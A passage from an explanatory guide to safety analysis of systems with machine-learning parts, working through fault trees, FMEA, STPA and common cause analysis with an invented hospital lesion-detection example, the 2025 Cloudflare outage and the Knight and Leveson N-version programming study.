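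Designers can improve a system in two ways, by eliminating a cut set or by adding an event to one. In *Requirements and Risks II*, a lecture for a Carnegie Mellon course, Kang gives the example of a system that keeps a car in its lane. If an infrared sensor is added, two sensors have to fail instead of one.

C needs the same name in both branches. Suppose one analyst writes "artefact hides lesion from models" in the software branch, and a colleague writes "lesion obscured on screen" in the physician's branch. A program will treat these as separate events and multiply their probabilities, giving (0.002 + 0.0025 + 0.001) × (0.1 + 0.002) = 0.000561, or 56 missed lesions in 100,000. Adding the shared event has then barely changed the total. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a failure with two names under an AND gate looks like a double failure, and they recommend agreeing on a naming scheme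 before drawing anything. They apply the same rule to human errors. If a technician's wrong settings spoil the image for both the models and the physician, that mistake needs one name throughout the tree.

Even with correct names, calculating each gate separately and multiplying upwards gives the same wrong answer of 56. Gate-by-gate arithmetic is reliable only for true trees, and *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) explains that a fault tree with a shared event is technically a more general kind of graph. The analyst therefore finds the minimal cut sets before putting in numbers.

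The example also shows a weakness in the advice to start with the OR gates. Only the minimal cut sets show that the artefact alone is enough to cause the missed lesion, because C sits below the AND gate at the top of the tree, which looks like a safeguard. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) shows that any event in a minimal cut set qualifies as a cause under a standard formal theory of causation, so investigators can also use the sets to list possible causes after an accident.

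### How to represent a learned component

A fault tree usually represents a valve as one box. It can represent a learned model the same way, or in one of two other ways.

The simplest way to represent a model in a fault tree is as a single basic event, such as "model A misses the lesion", with a probability of 0.05. The team can measure this probability on a test set, even for a purchased model whose workings the vendor keeps secret. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) takes this approach for driverless freight trains. One detection channel uses a neural network, the other uses conventional image processing, and the system reports an obstacle if either channel does. The analysis represents the network's blind spots as a single residual probability.

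That probability has to be tiny because the tolerable rate is one missed obstacle in ten million hours. Estimating such a small probability by counting errors would take an enormous number of images. Gleirscher and colleagues propose dividing the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, then drawing random test images until every class has appeared. Obstacle images that fit no class are ones the network would miss, and if there are many, the developers retrain it. The group concludes that three of these two-channel modules could meet the target, under assumptions that include independence.

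A single event averages over all inputs, so the second option is to split it by input condition. With the uneven miss rates described earlier, 32% for the unusual tenth of lesions and 2% for the rest, model A's single event becomes two:

- unusual lesion, and model A misses it: 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.032
- ordinary lesion, and model A misses it: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

They still add up to 0.05, but the tree now shows that the unusual lesions cause 64% of the misses. A clinic with different patients can adjust the tree by changing the proportions. The unusual lesion is a triggering condition in Burton's sense. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a car industry standard that applies the same idea to hazards that arise without a broken part.

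Splitting can go wrong if the tree treats a condition as all or nothing. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) analysed a car with two sensors, using realistic but invented numbers. In their fault tree, the second sensor's detector fails only in dense traffic, and the system misses an object only if both sensors miss it. Under this tree, eliminating dense traffic would eliminate missed objects. In their Bayesian network, a diagram in which each condition only changes the probability of the next event, eliminating dense traffic reduced missed objects by a factor of 3.59.

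A fault tree can avoid part of this problem with an INHIBIT gate, which lets a condition lead to a failure only some of the time. The 32% above works this way. But the gate doesn't help when conditions influence each other. Gansch and colleagues' tree gives every object a 10% chance of being largely hidden. In their network, the chance is 27% for a small object in dense traffic and 1% for a large object in light traffic.

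The third option is to combine the model's error with a failed monitor under an AND gate. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) does this for a car that brakes when its vision model detects an obstacle. A second network, the monitor, checks whether each image resembles the training data, and the car also brakes if one doesn't. The car fails to brake for a real obstacle only if the vision model misses it or responds too late and the monitor also fails to flag the image.

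The second input should be "the monitor raises no alarm" rather than "the monitor makes an error", because a monitor that correctly classifies an image as ordinary gives no protection if the vision model then misses something in it. Suppose the hospital adds such a monitor to model A. It flags 90% of unfamiliar scans and no familiar ones, but only a fifth of the model's misses occur on unfamiliar scans. Multiplying the model's miss rate of 0.05 by the monitor's 10% error rate gives 0.005, which is far too low. The monitor raises no alarm for any of the misses on familiar scans or for a tenth of those on unfamiliar scans, so the correct figure is 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.041.

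This form shows how a safeguard helps, but one tree can't show its drawbacks. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore analyse a second top event, braking when there is no obstacle. A false alarm from either network is enough to cause it, so the tree uses an OR gate, and the monitor makes this failure more likely. The two networks also share a processor, and a slow monitor can make the vision model miss its deadline. By adjusting both networks together, Yuhas and Easwaran reduced the overall risk by up to 42.3% with the same average processor use. They also list eight assumptions behind the calculation, so readers can challenge each one.

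A team can start with single events and split only those that contribute most to the system's failures. At the hospital, the models' joint misses account for 25 of the 235 missed lesions, so dividing model A's errors into ten kinds would refine only a small part of the total. It would be better to first find out which scanners and kinds of streak cause the artefact.

### What the tree leaves out

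A fault tree contains only the causes that its author thought of. Kang tells students that a complete tree is generally impossible, but still considers the exercise valuable because it makes people write down how the system could fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest checking the tree against records of past failures and asking why any of those failures are missing from it. They also write that a probability of one in a billion or lower is "fictitious" and usually means that the analyst has missed a more likely route to the accident.

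Ordinary gates also ignore timing. An AND gate has the same output whichever event comes first, but the order can matter. For example, if the merged result arrives after the physician has signed the report, the software may have found the lesion without helping the patient. A PRIORITY AND gate can specify an order. For more complicated timing, the analyst needs a model of how the system changes over time.

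Feedback is harder to include, because an event in a fault tree can't be its own cause. When two systems send signals to each other, Stamatelatos and colleagues cut the loop by including only the internal failures of the system that sends the signal. At the hospital, physicians' reports might become training labels for the next version of the models. If a physician overlooks a lesion, that version could learn to overlook similar ones. A tree for one scan can't show this. The maintenance agent has a similar loop when it saves a wrong note and reads it again in a later session.

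Analysts often handle such gaps with cautious assumptions. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, object that this leaves an unknown margin of safety, possibly far too large or too small. They keep the fault tree but identify groups of events that affect each other, such as failures of machines that share a load and work harder when one of them stops. For each group, they replace the product of the separate probabilities with a joint probability, taken from data or a more detailed model of the group. This is a sensible compromise because most of the tree stays easy to read, but someone still has to notice which events affect each other.

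The algebra can't detect a shared cause that is missing from the tree. It handled the artefact correctly because C was the same event with the same name in both branches. A and B are different events, so the calculation treats them as independent, even if both models learned from the same flawed labels. Kang calls independence a reasonable assumption for mechanical failures but leaves it as a question for machine-learning components. Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test of independence between their two channels, even though only one uses a neural network.

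## What bottom-up and top-down analysis each find and miss

The image artefact is much less important in the hospital's FMEA than in its fault tree. Its RPN in the FMEA worksheet is 81, compared with 288 for a lesion that model A misses. In the fault tree, it accounts for 200 of the 235 missed lesions in every 100,000 cases. Both analyses use the same probability for the artefact, 0.002, so the difference comes from how they treat the physician.

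### A wrong score in the worksheet

The team gave the artefact a detection score of 3 because a streak across a scan is easy to see. But seeing the streak doesn't reveal the lesion under it, and it helps the patient only if someone orders a new scan. Under the fault tree's assumption that nobody does, the physician provides no control for this failure, so the detection score should be 10. That raises the RPN from 81 to 3 × 9 × 10 = 270 and the Action Priority from Low to High.

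Even after the correction, the artefact ranks just below the model miss. The row for model A leaves out model B, which would find most of the lesions A misses if the two models err independently. A better detection score can't fix this omission, because the row describes one failure on the assumption that everything else works.

The mistake was arguably the team's rather than a flaw in FMEA. An analyst should trace each effect through every stage it reaches, and the scan goes to the physician's screen as well as to the models. If the team had followed the artefact to the screen, they would have found an image with no visible lesion and would not have named the physician as a control. A fault tree doesn't guarantee the right answer either. If its author had left the artefact out of the physician's branch, the total would have been the original 55.

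The reply is correct, but the mistake is easier to make in a worksheet. There the physician is only an entry in the column for detection controls, and the hospital's worksheet has the same entry in every row, so a tired team will soon start copying it. In the fault tree, the physician missing the lesion is an event under an AND gate. The analyst has to list the causes of that event before going on, and will probably think of a bad image.

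### A failure missing from the tree

Analysts can also use the worksheet to correct the tree. The scanner's function is to deliver a complete, readable image of the right patient within two minutes. Applying the guide word "incorrect" to "the right patient" produces a failure mode unrelated to image quality, in which a technician files a scan under the wrong name.

Suppose a patient with a lesion gets the report on a healthy person's scan. The models and the physician correctly find no lesion in that scan, so the signed report doesn't mention the patient's lesion. That omission is the top event, but the hospital's tree has no event for the mix-up because its author asked only how the software and the physician could overlook a lesion.

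The mix-up belongs in both branches of the tree, like the artefact, and would be a minimal cut set on its own. If it happened in one scan in 10,000, it would add about 10 missed lesions per 100,000. Post-processing errors are ten times as common but also add 10, because the physician catches most of them. This hospital checks a barcode on each patient's wristband and treats mix-ups as negligible, so its total stays at 235, but it should still write that assumption beside the tree.

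### Combinations and shared causes

An example from Stamatelatos and colleagues shows why FMEA handles combinations of failures poorly. Two amplifiers work in parallel, and each fails with a probability of 0.001. A short circuit in either one disables the system. An open circuit, which accounts for 90% of failures, does not, because the other amplifier keeps working. The FMEA therefore classes open circuits as non-critical and adds up the probabilities of the remaining failures, which gives a system failure probability of 0.0002. It has no entry for two open circuits at once. This omission hardly matters if the amplifiers fail independently, since the probability of both failing open is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million, but it matters a great deal if one event can open both circuits.

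The handbook describes an extension called the double failure matrix, which has a cell for every pair of failures. The matrix suits only small systems. A worksheet with 100 failure modes has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The hospital would need the groups of three, because one of its minimal cut sets consists of misses by model A, model B and the physician.

A fault tree can combine any number of events, but it reveals a shared cause only if that cause has the same name in every branch where it appears, as the misnamed artefact showed.

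Neither method finds a dependency between two different events if nobody has named it. The hospital's worksheet lists "few faint lesions in the training labels" as a cause in both model A's row and model B's, which suggests that the models will miss the same lesions. But an FMEA has no step for comparing causes across rows. The tree stops at A and B, one level above the labels, and multiplies their probabilities. If one team had written "few faint lesions in the labels" and the other "annotators short of time", the worksheet would not have shown even this sign of a link. Finding such links requires a separate search with its own checklist.

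### Harm without a failure

FMEA and fault trees both deal mainly in things that go wrong with a part or a person. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals in control, meaning who or what gives instructions, and what information comes back. Rismani and colleagues divide it into four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with each controller, its control actions (the instructions it gives) and the feedback it receives.
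3. Ask of each control action how it could be unsafe if it were missing, wrong or badly timed.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, for instance because a controller lacks some feedback.

At the hospital, the loss is a patient whose cancer goes untreated. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| Controller | Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
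| Physician | Order a new scan | Missing: a streak covers part of the image, and the physician reports on the rest | The screen doesn't mark the area that the models couldn't read |
| Department manager | Set the reading time | Wrong: one minute for any scan with an empty list | The manager knows how fast physicians read, but not which lesions other doctors find later |
| Data team | Announce a new detection threshold | Too late: physicians spend a week relying on lists that leave out more than they used to | The team doesn't know which threshold the physicians have in mind |

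The manager's decision illustrates what STPA adds. Physicians nearly always agree with an empty list, because most patients have no lesion. Given this high agreement, the manager shortens the reading time for those scans to clear a backlog. But the physician is the last person who can catch a lesion the software missed, and now has less time to do it. No component has failed, since the software meets its specification, the physicians keep to the schedule, and the manager acts sensibly on the figures available.

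Suppose the shorter reading time raises the share of the software's misses that physicians also overlook from 10% to 30%. The fault tree then gives 200 + 75 + 30 = 305 missed lesions per 100,000 instead of 235. It can't show why physicians overlook more, because it treats their error as a basic event with a fixed probability. A thorough FMEA might find the problem through the guide word "too little", but the team could easily record it as human error and recommend training.

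STPA has the opposite weakness. It doesn't estimate probabilities, so the hospital couldn't use it to decide whether to address the reading time or the scanner first. It also depends on the control structure the analyst draws, so if the diagram leaves out a manager, the analysis will miss that manager's unsafe actions.

### Evidence from machine learning and radiotherapy

The closest thing to a comparison on a machine-learning system is the 2023 study of text-to-image models, in which Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to three parts of the pipeline:

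| Part of the pipeline | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Integrating the model into a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and don't mean that the methods found the same things. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units, and neither list was meant to be complete, so the contents are more informative than the totals. Both methods found that a filter for non-English text also removes new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA found that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. It also found a missing feedback loop, because the product team never saw the results of the filter that checks finished images.

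These extra findings are plausible, because an FMEA of the filtering steps has no row for a conversation between two teams. But the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the methods. The lead author ran all six analyses and used the same interviews and workshops for each, so an idea from one could easily carry over into another. Four members of the group had used the methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The group also notes that such lists are hard to validate because they mostly describe things that haven't happened.

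In the earlier interview study, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of the two methods. The participants worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Between June and August 2022, each heard a five-minute introduction to each method and then discussed it for about ten minutes. The interviewer alternated which method came first and used examples from outside machine learning, a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA.

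Participants liked the structure that both methods offered. They found that STPA helped them think about the people around a model from the start, while FMEA gave them little help with this. They also expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams, and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it. Large models posed the same technical difficulty for both methods. They have no obvious internal parts, so it is hard to list their functions or draw their control structure. These are first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering. They help identify obstacles to adoption but don't show which method finds more failures.

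Radiotherapy has more practical experience with these methods. In *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (American Association of Physicists in Medicine), Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) applied process mapping, FMEA and fault trees to a treatment that shapes the radiation dose to fit the tumour. They looked at the whole process because, in several reviews, process flaws caused far more radiotherapy accidents than isolated equipment or calculation errors did.

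The FMEA showed the group which steps most needed attention. The fault tree showed where an error could reach the patient without meeting any check, and which underlying causes, such as poor training or a lack of standard procedures, kept recurring. The group also warns against using one late check to catch errors from many earlier steps, because even if the check works, staff may not be able to tell which step went wrong. The physician at the invented hospital is such a check.

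The report is a worked example, though, not a trial. The group agreed on the analysis by consensus and based it on the process at one member's institution. The report suggests that clinics look for changes in their incident records over a year or so after acting on an analysis. That would be a useful test, but the report includes no such results. The popularity of these methods in hospitals is also weak evidence that they work, because some of their use is compulsory. Since 2001, the main US hospital accreditor has required a risk assessment of one high-risk procedure a year and made clear that it expected hospitals to use FMEA.

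Mercolli and colleagues, who brought the Task Group 100 method to machine learning, say that a fault tree helps uncover connections between steps that an FMEA may hide. They also cite a particle therapy group that considers it most effective to combine top-down and bottom-up analysis. Both are reasonable expert opinions.

None of these studies is a controlled comparison of the methods on a machine-learning system. A convincing comparison would give separate teams the same system with planted defects, assign each team one method, and count the defects each team found and the hours it spent. Until someone does this, the case for combining the methods rests mainly on reasoning about what each can represent.

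### Combining the methods

Huq and colleagues map the process first, then carry out the FMEA, build the fault tree and design the checks. In the AAPM's *FTA Guide* for clinics, a fault tree analysis also starts with the FMEA. But Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that joining FMEA rows does not produce a fault tree.

The hospital's worksheet shows why. The rows for the artefact, model A, model B and post-processing all end in the same harm, a patient who goes home without a diagnosis. An analyst who put all four under one OR gate would get 0.002 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.103, or 10,300 missed lesions per 100,000, when the correct figure is 235. The estimate is too high because each row describes how a failure could lead to the harm but leaves out what else has to go wrong.

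The two pieces of advice are compatible if the analyst uses the worksheet to check the tree and not as its raw material. A sensible order is:

1. Map the operating chain and the development chain.
2. Draw the control structure and carry out a short STPA. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because it is often harder to change how parts of a system interact than to change one part.
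3. Carry out the FMEA, leaving existing checks out of the first scoring as Huq and colleagues do.
4. Build a fault tree for each of the worst harms, starting from the harm.
5. Compare the tree with the worksheet and correct both.
6. Search for shared causes, then choose the safeguards and repeat the analysis with them in place.

Most of the benefit comes from the comparison in step 5. Every worksheet row that can lead to the top event should have a matching event in the tree, and every basic event should have a row. At the hospital, this check would add the patient mix-up to the tree and raise the artefact's detection score in the worksheet. A correction can also lower a score, as Mercolli and colleagues suggested for their model's detection score after drawing a tree.

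The comparison works best if different people prepare the worksheet and the tree, since one person will tend to miss the same things in both. The National Academies similarly recommend that several teams independently write the requirements for a machine-learning system, with good agreement being a sign that the requirements are valid.

Even the six illustrative analyses of text-to-image models took 60 to 72 hours in all. Huq and colleagues describe a much larger analysis at Johns Hopkins University, with 269 steps in the process map and 159 failure modes in the FMEA. They say their team members faced a steep learning curve. More paperwork can also make an analysis worse, because a team with three sets of forms may concentrate on completing them, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call mistaking form for substance.

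Skipping the fault tree risks fixing the wrong problem. With only its original worksheet, the hospital would have retrained model A and left the main cause of missed lesions in place. A few days spent on a fault tree is little work compared with retraining a model.

Small teams can limit the work by starting with one high-risk procedure. Huq and colleagues think many clinics will only ever need a series of small projects. Teams can also be selective about fault trees, which are most useful where safety depends on a backup or a second check. The hospital needs one for missed lesions because two models and a physician each have a chance to catch a lesion before the patient is harmed. It doesn't need one for late results if a single overloaded server can cause them, because the worksheet already lists that failure.

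## Searching for shared causes

The hospital's fault tree treats the two models' misses as independent, but neither the tree nor the worksheet can show whether they are. Common cause analysis is a separate search for causes that such events might share. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engine that bursts and throws debris into several parts of an aircraft at once.

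The more redundancy a system has, the more this search matters. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, points out that adding spare units cannot bring a system's failure probability below that of its common causes. In the hospital's tree, the image artefact keeps the rate at or above 200 missed lesions per 100,000, however many models the hospital buys.

### The procedure

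The nuclear industry's procedure comes from NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guidelines on modelling common cause failures. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that the guidelines treat a common cause failure as the result of a root cause combined with a coupling factor. At Browns Ferry, the root cause was the fire and the coupling factor was the shared cable room. Engineers can address either one, by preventing fires or by running the cables through different rooms.

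For a system with learned components, the procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Find the components whose joint failure matters. These are the events under the fault tree's AND gates, along with anything the worksheet calls a backup or a second check. At the hospital, they are models A and B, and then the software and the physician.
2. List what those components share, such as their design, hardware, function, staff, procedures, location and environment.
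3. For each shared item, name a root cause and say how it would reach the components. "Shared labels" is only a coupling factor. "The annotators skipped faint lesions, so neither model learned to report them" also gives the cause.
4. Screen the results. Drop any cause that couldn't defeat the components in the same case, or that is too rare or too mild to matter, and write down the reason.
5. Record the existing defence against each remaining cause. If there isn't one, write "none".

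The second step depends heavily on judgement. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* explains that the American standard for nuclear risk analysis names four coupling factors: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. But analysts have no guidance on how to weigh them, so they rely on experience. It also warns that components from different manufacturers can have the same design. At one plant in 1998, a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Similarly, machine-learning models from two vendors can have the same weakness if both vendors started from the same downloaded model.

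Nuclear analysts usually group only redundant components within one system, largely because the industry collects its failure data that way. The NRC accepts that ignoring links between systems understates the risk. An analyst who did the same at the hospital would group model A with model B and leave out the physician, who is a very different kind of component but looks at the same scan.

The aerospace guidelines ARP4761 divide the search into three parts. Zonal analysis examines how the equipment in each area of the aircraft could damage its neighbours. Particular risks analysis considers one outside event at a time, such as a bird strike. Common mode analysis starts from the fault tree's AND gates and checks whether the events under each gate are independent, using a checklist that covers design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. Common mode analysis is the closest to what a machine-learning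 team needs, since most of what the team's models share has no physical location.

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls this search dependent failure analysis and includes cascading failures. Analysts look for "dependent failure initiators", which are root causes that could make several elements fail, and sort the coupling factors into classes such as shared resources, shared inputs and components of identical type. The broader scope is useful at the hospital because it covers the physician who looks less carefully after seeing an empty list, a case that a search for common causes alone could leave out.

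### Coupling factors in machine learning

The nuclear checklist needs to be adapted for machine learning, because two models can run in different buildings and still have learned the same mistake. The table lists twelve coupling factors to check. The feature store in the tenth row is a database of prepared inputs that several models read.

| Coupling factor | How one cause reaches several components | Record that would reveal it |
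|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt or a wrong setting spoils the image for every model and person who uses it | A diagram of where each sensor's output goes |
| Preprocessing code | One wrong scaling factor darkens the input to every model | The code version and settings behind each model |
| Training data | Models trained on the same collection lack the same rare cases | The name, version and source of each model's data |
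| Labels | Models learn the annotators' habits, even from different images | Who labelled each dataset, and their instructions |
| Pretrained base model | Every model adapted from it can inherit its blind spots | The base model's name and version, including for purchased models |
| Specification | Separate teams correctly build what the document wrongly asks for | The version of the requirements each team used |
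| Test set | A gap in the test hides the same weakness in every model that passes | The test set's version and the source of its answers |
| Prompt template | An ambiguous instruction misleads every agent that receives it | The template's history and a list of the agents that use it |
| Retrieval corpus | An outdated document misleads both an agent and the agent that checks its answer | A log of the documents behind each answer |
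| Feature store | A wrong or late value enters several models at once | A list of the models that read each feature |
| Hosting provider | An outage stops a model and its backup together | The provider and region for each model, and the provider's own suppliers |
| Update channel | A faulty file reaches every machine within minutes | A release log with times and destinations |

The specification is easy to overlook as a shared cause because every component that follows it passes its tests. *Hazard analysis for identifying common cause failures of digital safety systems* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) cites earlier research on software accidents, which found that most of the serious accidents involved defects in the requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them. If the hospital's specification requires both teams' models to ignore lesions under 5 millimetres, both models will ignore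 a dangerous 4-millimetre lesion even if they are built perfectly.

Components often share some factors but not others. Shorthill and colleagues analysed a reactor shutdown system with eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. All eight run the same software, but each division has its own sensors. They therefore placed each processor in two groups, one of all eight and one of the two that receive the same sensor readings. They note that physical separation protects software only if it changes the software's inputs. Similarly, if two copies of model A were connected to different scanners, a streak from one scanner might affect only one copy, but both would still miss the lesions that the training labels left out.

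The NRC wants to remove most overlapping groups because they can lead to double-counting failures. That rule is good for a calculation, but it shouldn't limit the search. An analyst can list every overlap first and decide later how to count each failure only once.

Deliberate attacks need their own row. Researchers have often found that an input crafted to fool one model also fools others, including models the attacker has never seen. The root cause is the attacker, and the coupling factor is whatever the models have learned in common, which may be hard to identify. Miss rates measured on ordinary scans are a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker chooses inputs that work. A second model may therefore add little protection against someone who can alter scans. The physician may add more, since changes that fool a model, like the noise Mercolli and colleagues added to a liver scan, can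 be too faint to affect a person's reading. The record to check is the list of people and programs that can change a scan before it reaches the models.

### The hospital's dependency table

A dependency table has one column for each component whose joint failure matters and one row for each thing they might share. The hospital's first version looks like this:

| Shared item | Model A | Model B | Physician | Possible root cause | Existing defence |
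|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Yes | Yes | Yes | A dirty detector leaves a streak over the lesion | Routine cleaning |
| Preprocessing code | Yes | Yes | No | A scanner update changes the brightness range | None |
| Training labels | Yes | Yes | Unknown | The annotators skipped faint lesions | None |
| Base model | Yes | Unknown | No | The base model loses fine detail | None |
| Test set | Yes | Yes | No | The test labels also omit faint lesions | None |
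| Server | Yes | Yes | No | The server stops | Nobody signs a report until the list arrives |

The scanner comes first because it affects all three components, as the fault tree already shows.

The preprocessing code is new. A scaling error could make both models miss a lesion, but the physician could still find it because the physician's screen shows the original scan. If such an error affected one scan in 1,000 and made both models miss the lesion every time, it would add 0.001 × 0.1, or 10 missed lesions per 100,000.

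The team can screen out the server. Its failure would stop both models, but everyone would notice, and under the hospital's rule it would only cause a delay. The team should still keep the row, because the reason for dismissing the server would no longer hold if a manager later allowed physicians to sign reports without the list.

An "unknown" should count as a "yes" until someone finds the answer. For example, nobody recorded who drew the training labels. If the hospital's own physicians drew them, the faint lesions missing from the labels may be the kind they also overlook in practice. One habit could then cause all three events in the cut set ABH, and the product 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 would be too low an estimate of their joint probability. An analyst would miss this possibility if the table had columns for only the two models.

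The test set is a more awkward problem because the team measured the miss rates on it. Suppose the test scans contain 1,050 lesions but the annotators marked only 1,000. Model A misses 50 of the marked lesions, so its recorded miss rate is 5%. If it also misses all 50 unmarked lesions, its real miss rate is 100 in 1,050, or 9.5%. The same could be true of model B. Both models would then miss at least the 50 unmarked lesions, or 4.8% of the total, while the fault tree assumes that only 0.25% of lesions are missed by both.

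The test does not reveal this problem. If a model did find one of the unmarked lesions, the test would count it as a false alarm. To discover it, the hospital needs other people to relabel a sample of the scans without seeing the first labels.

Label errors have misled developers about many models at once. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection long used to compare image classifiers. On the images whose labels reviewers had corrected, larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones, although they did better against the original, wrong labels. A plausible explanation is that the training labels contained the same systematic errors and the larger models learned them more thoroughly. ImageNet's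 error rate is a poor guide to the rate in medical labels, but the hospital's models could also learn a systematic labelling error, and tests wouldn't reveal it if their labels contained the same error.

### A method for layers of redundancy

A dependency table works well for three components. It becomes unwieldy for a nuclear safety system, where dozens of processors back each other up in groups within groups. Bao and colleagues designed a method for these systems that combines a fault tree with STPA, the analysis of unsafe control actions:

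1. Draw the hardware in detail and show which signals pass between the parts.
2. Build a fault tree of the hardware failures, following the levels of redundancy.
3. Use STPA to list the unsafe control actions at each level. These represent the software failures.
4. Add the unsafe actions that could lead to the top event, placing each beside the hardware failure of the same component.
5. Where identical components have the same unsafe action, add events in which all of them fail together, one for each level of redundancy.
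6. Find the minimal cut sets and look for single events that defeat the whole system.
7. Look for the hidden faults behind those events and the conditions that trigger them, and advise the designers on removing them.

The worked example is a system that starts a reactor's emergency equipment. It has four divisions, each containing racks of logic processors, and the researchers identified 82 control actions in it. In one unsafe action, a processor doesn't send the start command when the reactor needs it. The fifth step turns this into four events: one processor fails, or all the processors in its rack, its division, or the whole system fail.

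The plant can also start the equipment through a separate protection system or the operators' manual controls. When the researchers left these out of the analysis, they found 13 single events that could each defeat all four divisions. Four were shared hardware failures and nine were shared software failures. When they included the backups, only one remained, a shared hardware failure of the interface modules that pass commands to the equipment.

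The number 13 depends partly on a simplifying assumption. The researchers treated all units with the same function as identical in hardware and software, which made every shared failure they considered possible. They say that an analysis of a real plant would have to account for the actual differences between its units. They also assigned no probabilities, so the result identifies places to investigate but doesn't show how likely any of the 13 events is.

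The fifth step is still useful for machine learning. In the hospital's tree, A and B counted as independent until someone noticed a link. Under this method, the analyst would add the event "both models miss the lesion from a shared cause" at the start and need a reason to remove it. This default is safer because an unnecessary event only takes some time to investigate, whereas a forgotten dependency makes the system look better than it is.

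The method is harder to apply to two different models than to two identical processors. Identical programs give the same wrong answer to the same input, but models A and B may agree on one kind of lesion and differ on another. The analyst therefore has to describe which lesions the joint event covers, and can find out how often the models miss the same ones only by measuring the correlation between their errors.

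Bittner and colleagues built a tool that can generate a fault tree in which one cause triggers several faults, either at the same time or one after another. The user has to define each common cause, and the tool treats all other faults as independent.

### A faulty file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, so that its customers can block automated visitors. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file for this model disrupted much of the company's network. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

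The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. A database query produced a new copy every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network. After engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, the query began to return duplicate entries from a second database because it didn't specify which one it needed. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the new file past the software's limit of 200.

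The machines ran two versions of the program that handles customers' traffic, and the file affected both. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. An analyst who looked only for identical symptoms might have recorded two unrelated failures.

The root cause was the query's hidden assumption about the database, and the coupling factor was the channel that delivered the file everywhere. Other services then failed in a cascade. For example, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page relied on a service that the outage had stopped.

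The engineers had trouble finding the cause. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, so at first the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted and which had no connection to the network, happened to go down too, and this led some of the engineers to suspect an attack on both. People investigating an outage can therefore see a common cause where there isn't one, which is the opposite of the hospital's mistake.

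The engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and replaced the bad one with an older version. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and every service had recovered by 17:06.

Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, to add more switches for turning features off across the network, and to review how each part of the traffic program fails. The first measure addresses the fault directly. Applying the HAZOP guide word "more" to the feature file would have suggested a file with too many entries, though that is easy to see afterwards. The initial list doesn't mention sending each file to a few machines first, which could have limited the damage. But Cloudflare distributes the file quickly to respond to new bots, and this step would have slowed that response.

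The outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the network monitoring service ThousandEyes (2025). A team that used one company's model as a backup for the other's could have lost access to both, even though the companies had trained their models on different data. To find the shared dependency beforehand, the team would have had to ask each company which suppliers its service relied on.

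## Measuring how often models fail together

The hospital's dependency table shows what models A and B share, but not how often they miss the same lesion. The fault tree calculates the probability that both miss it as 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is correct only if their misses are independent. Software engineers made the same assumption in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the computer uses the majority's output.

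### Why separately built programs fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

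Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and other students handled only one of these cases. The specification was clear on both points, but students at both universities misunderstood the same arithmetic and geometry.

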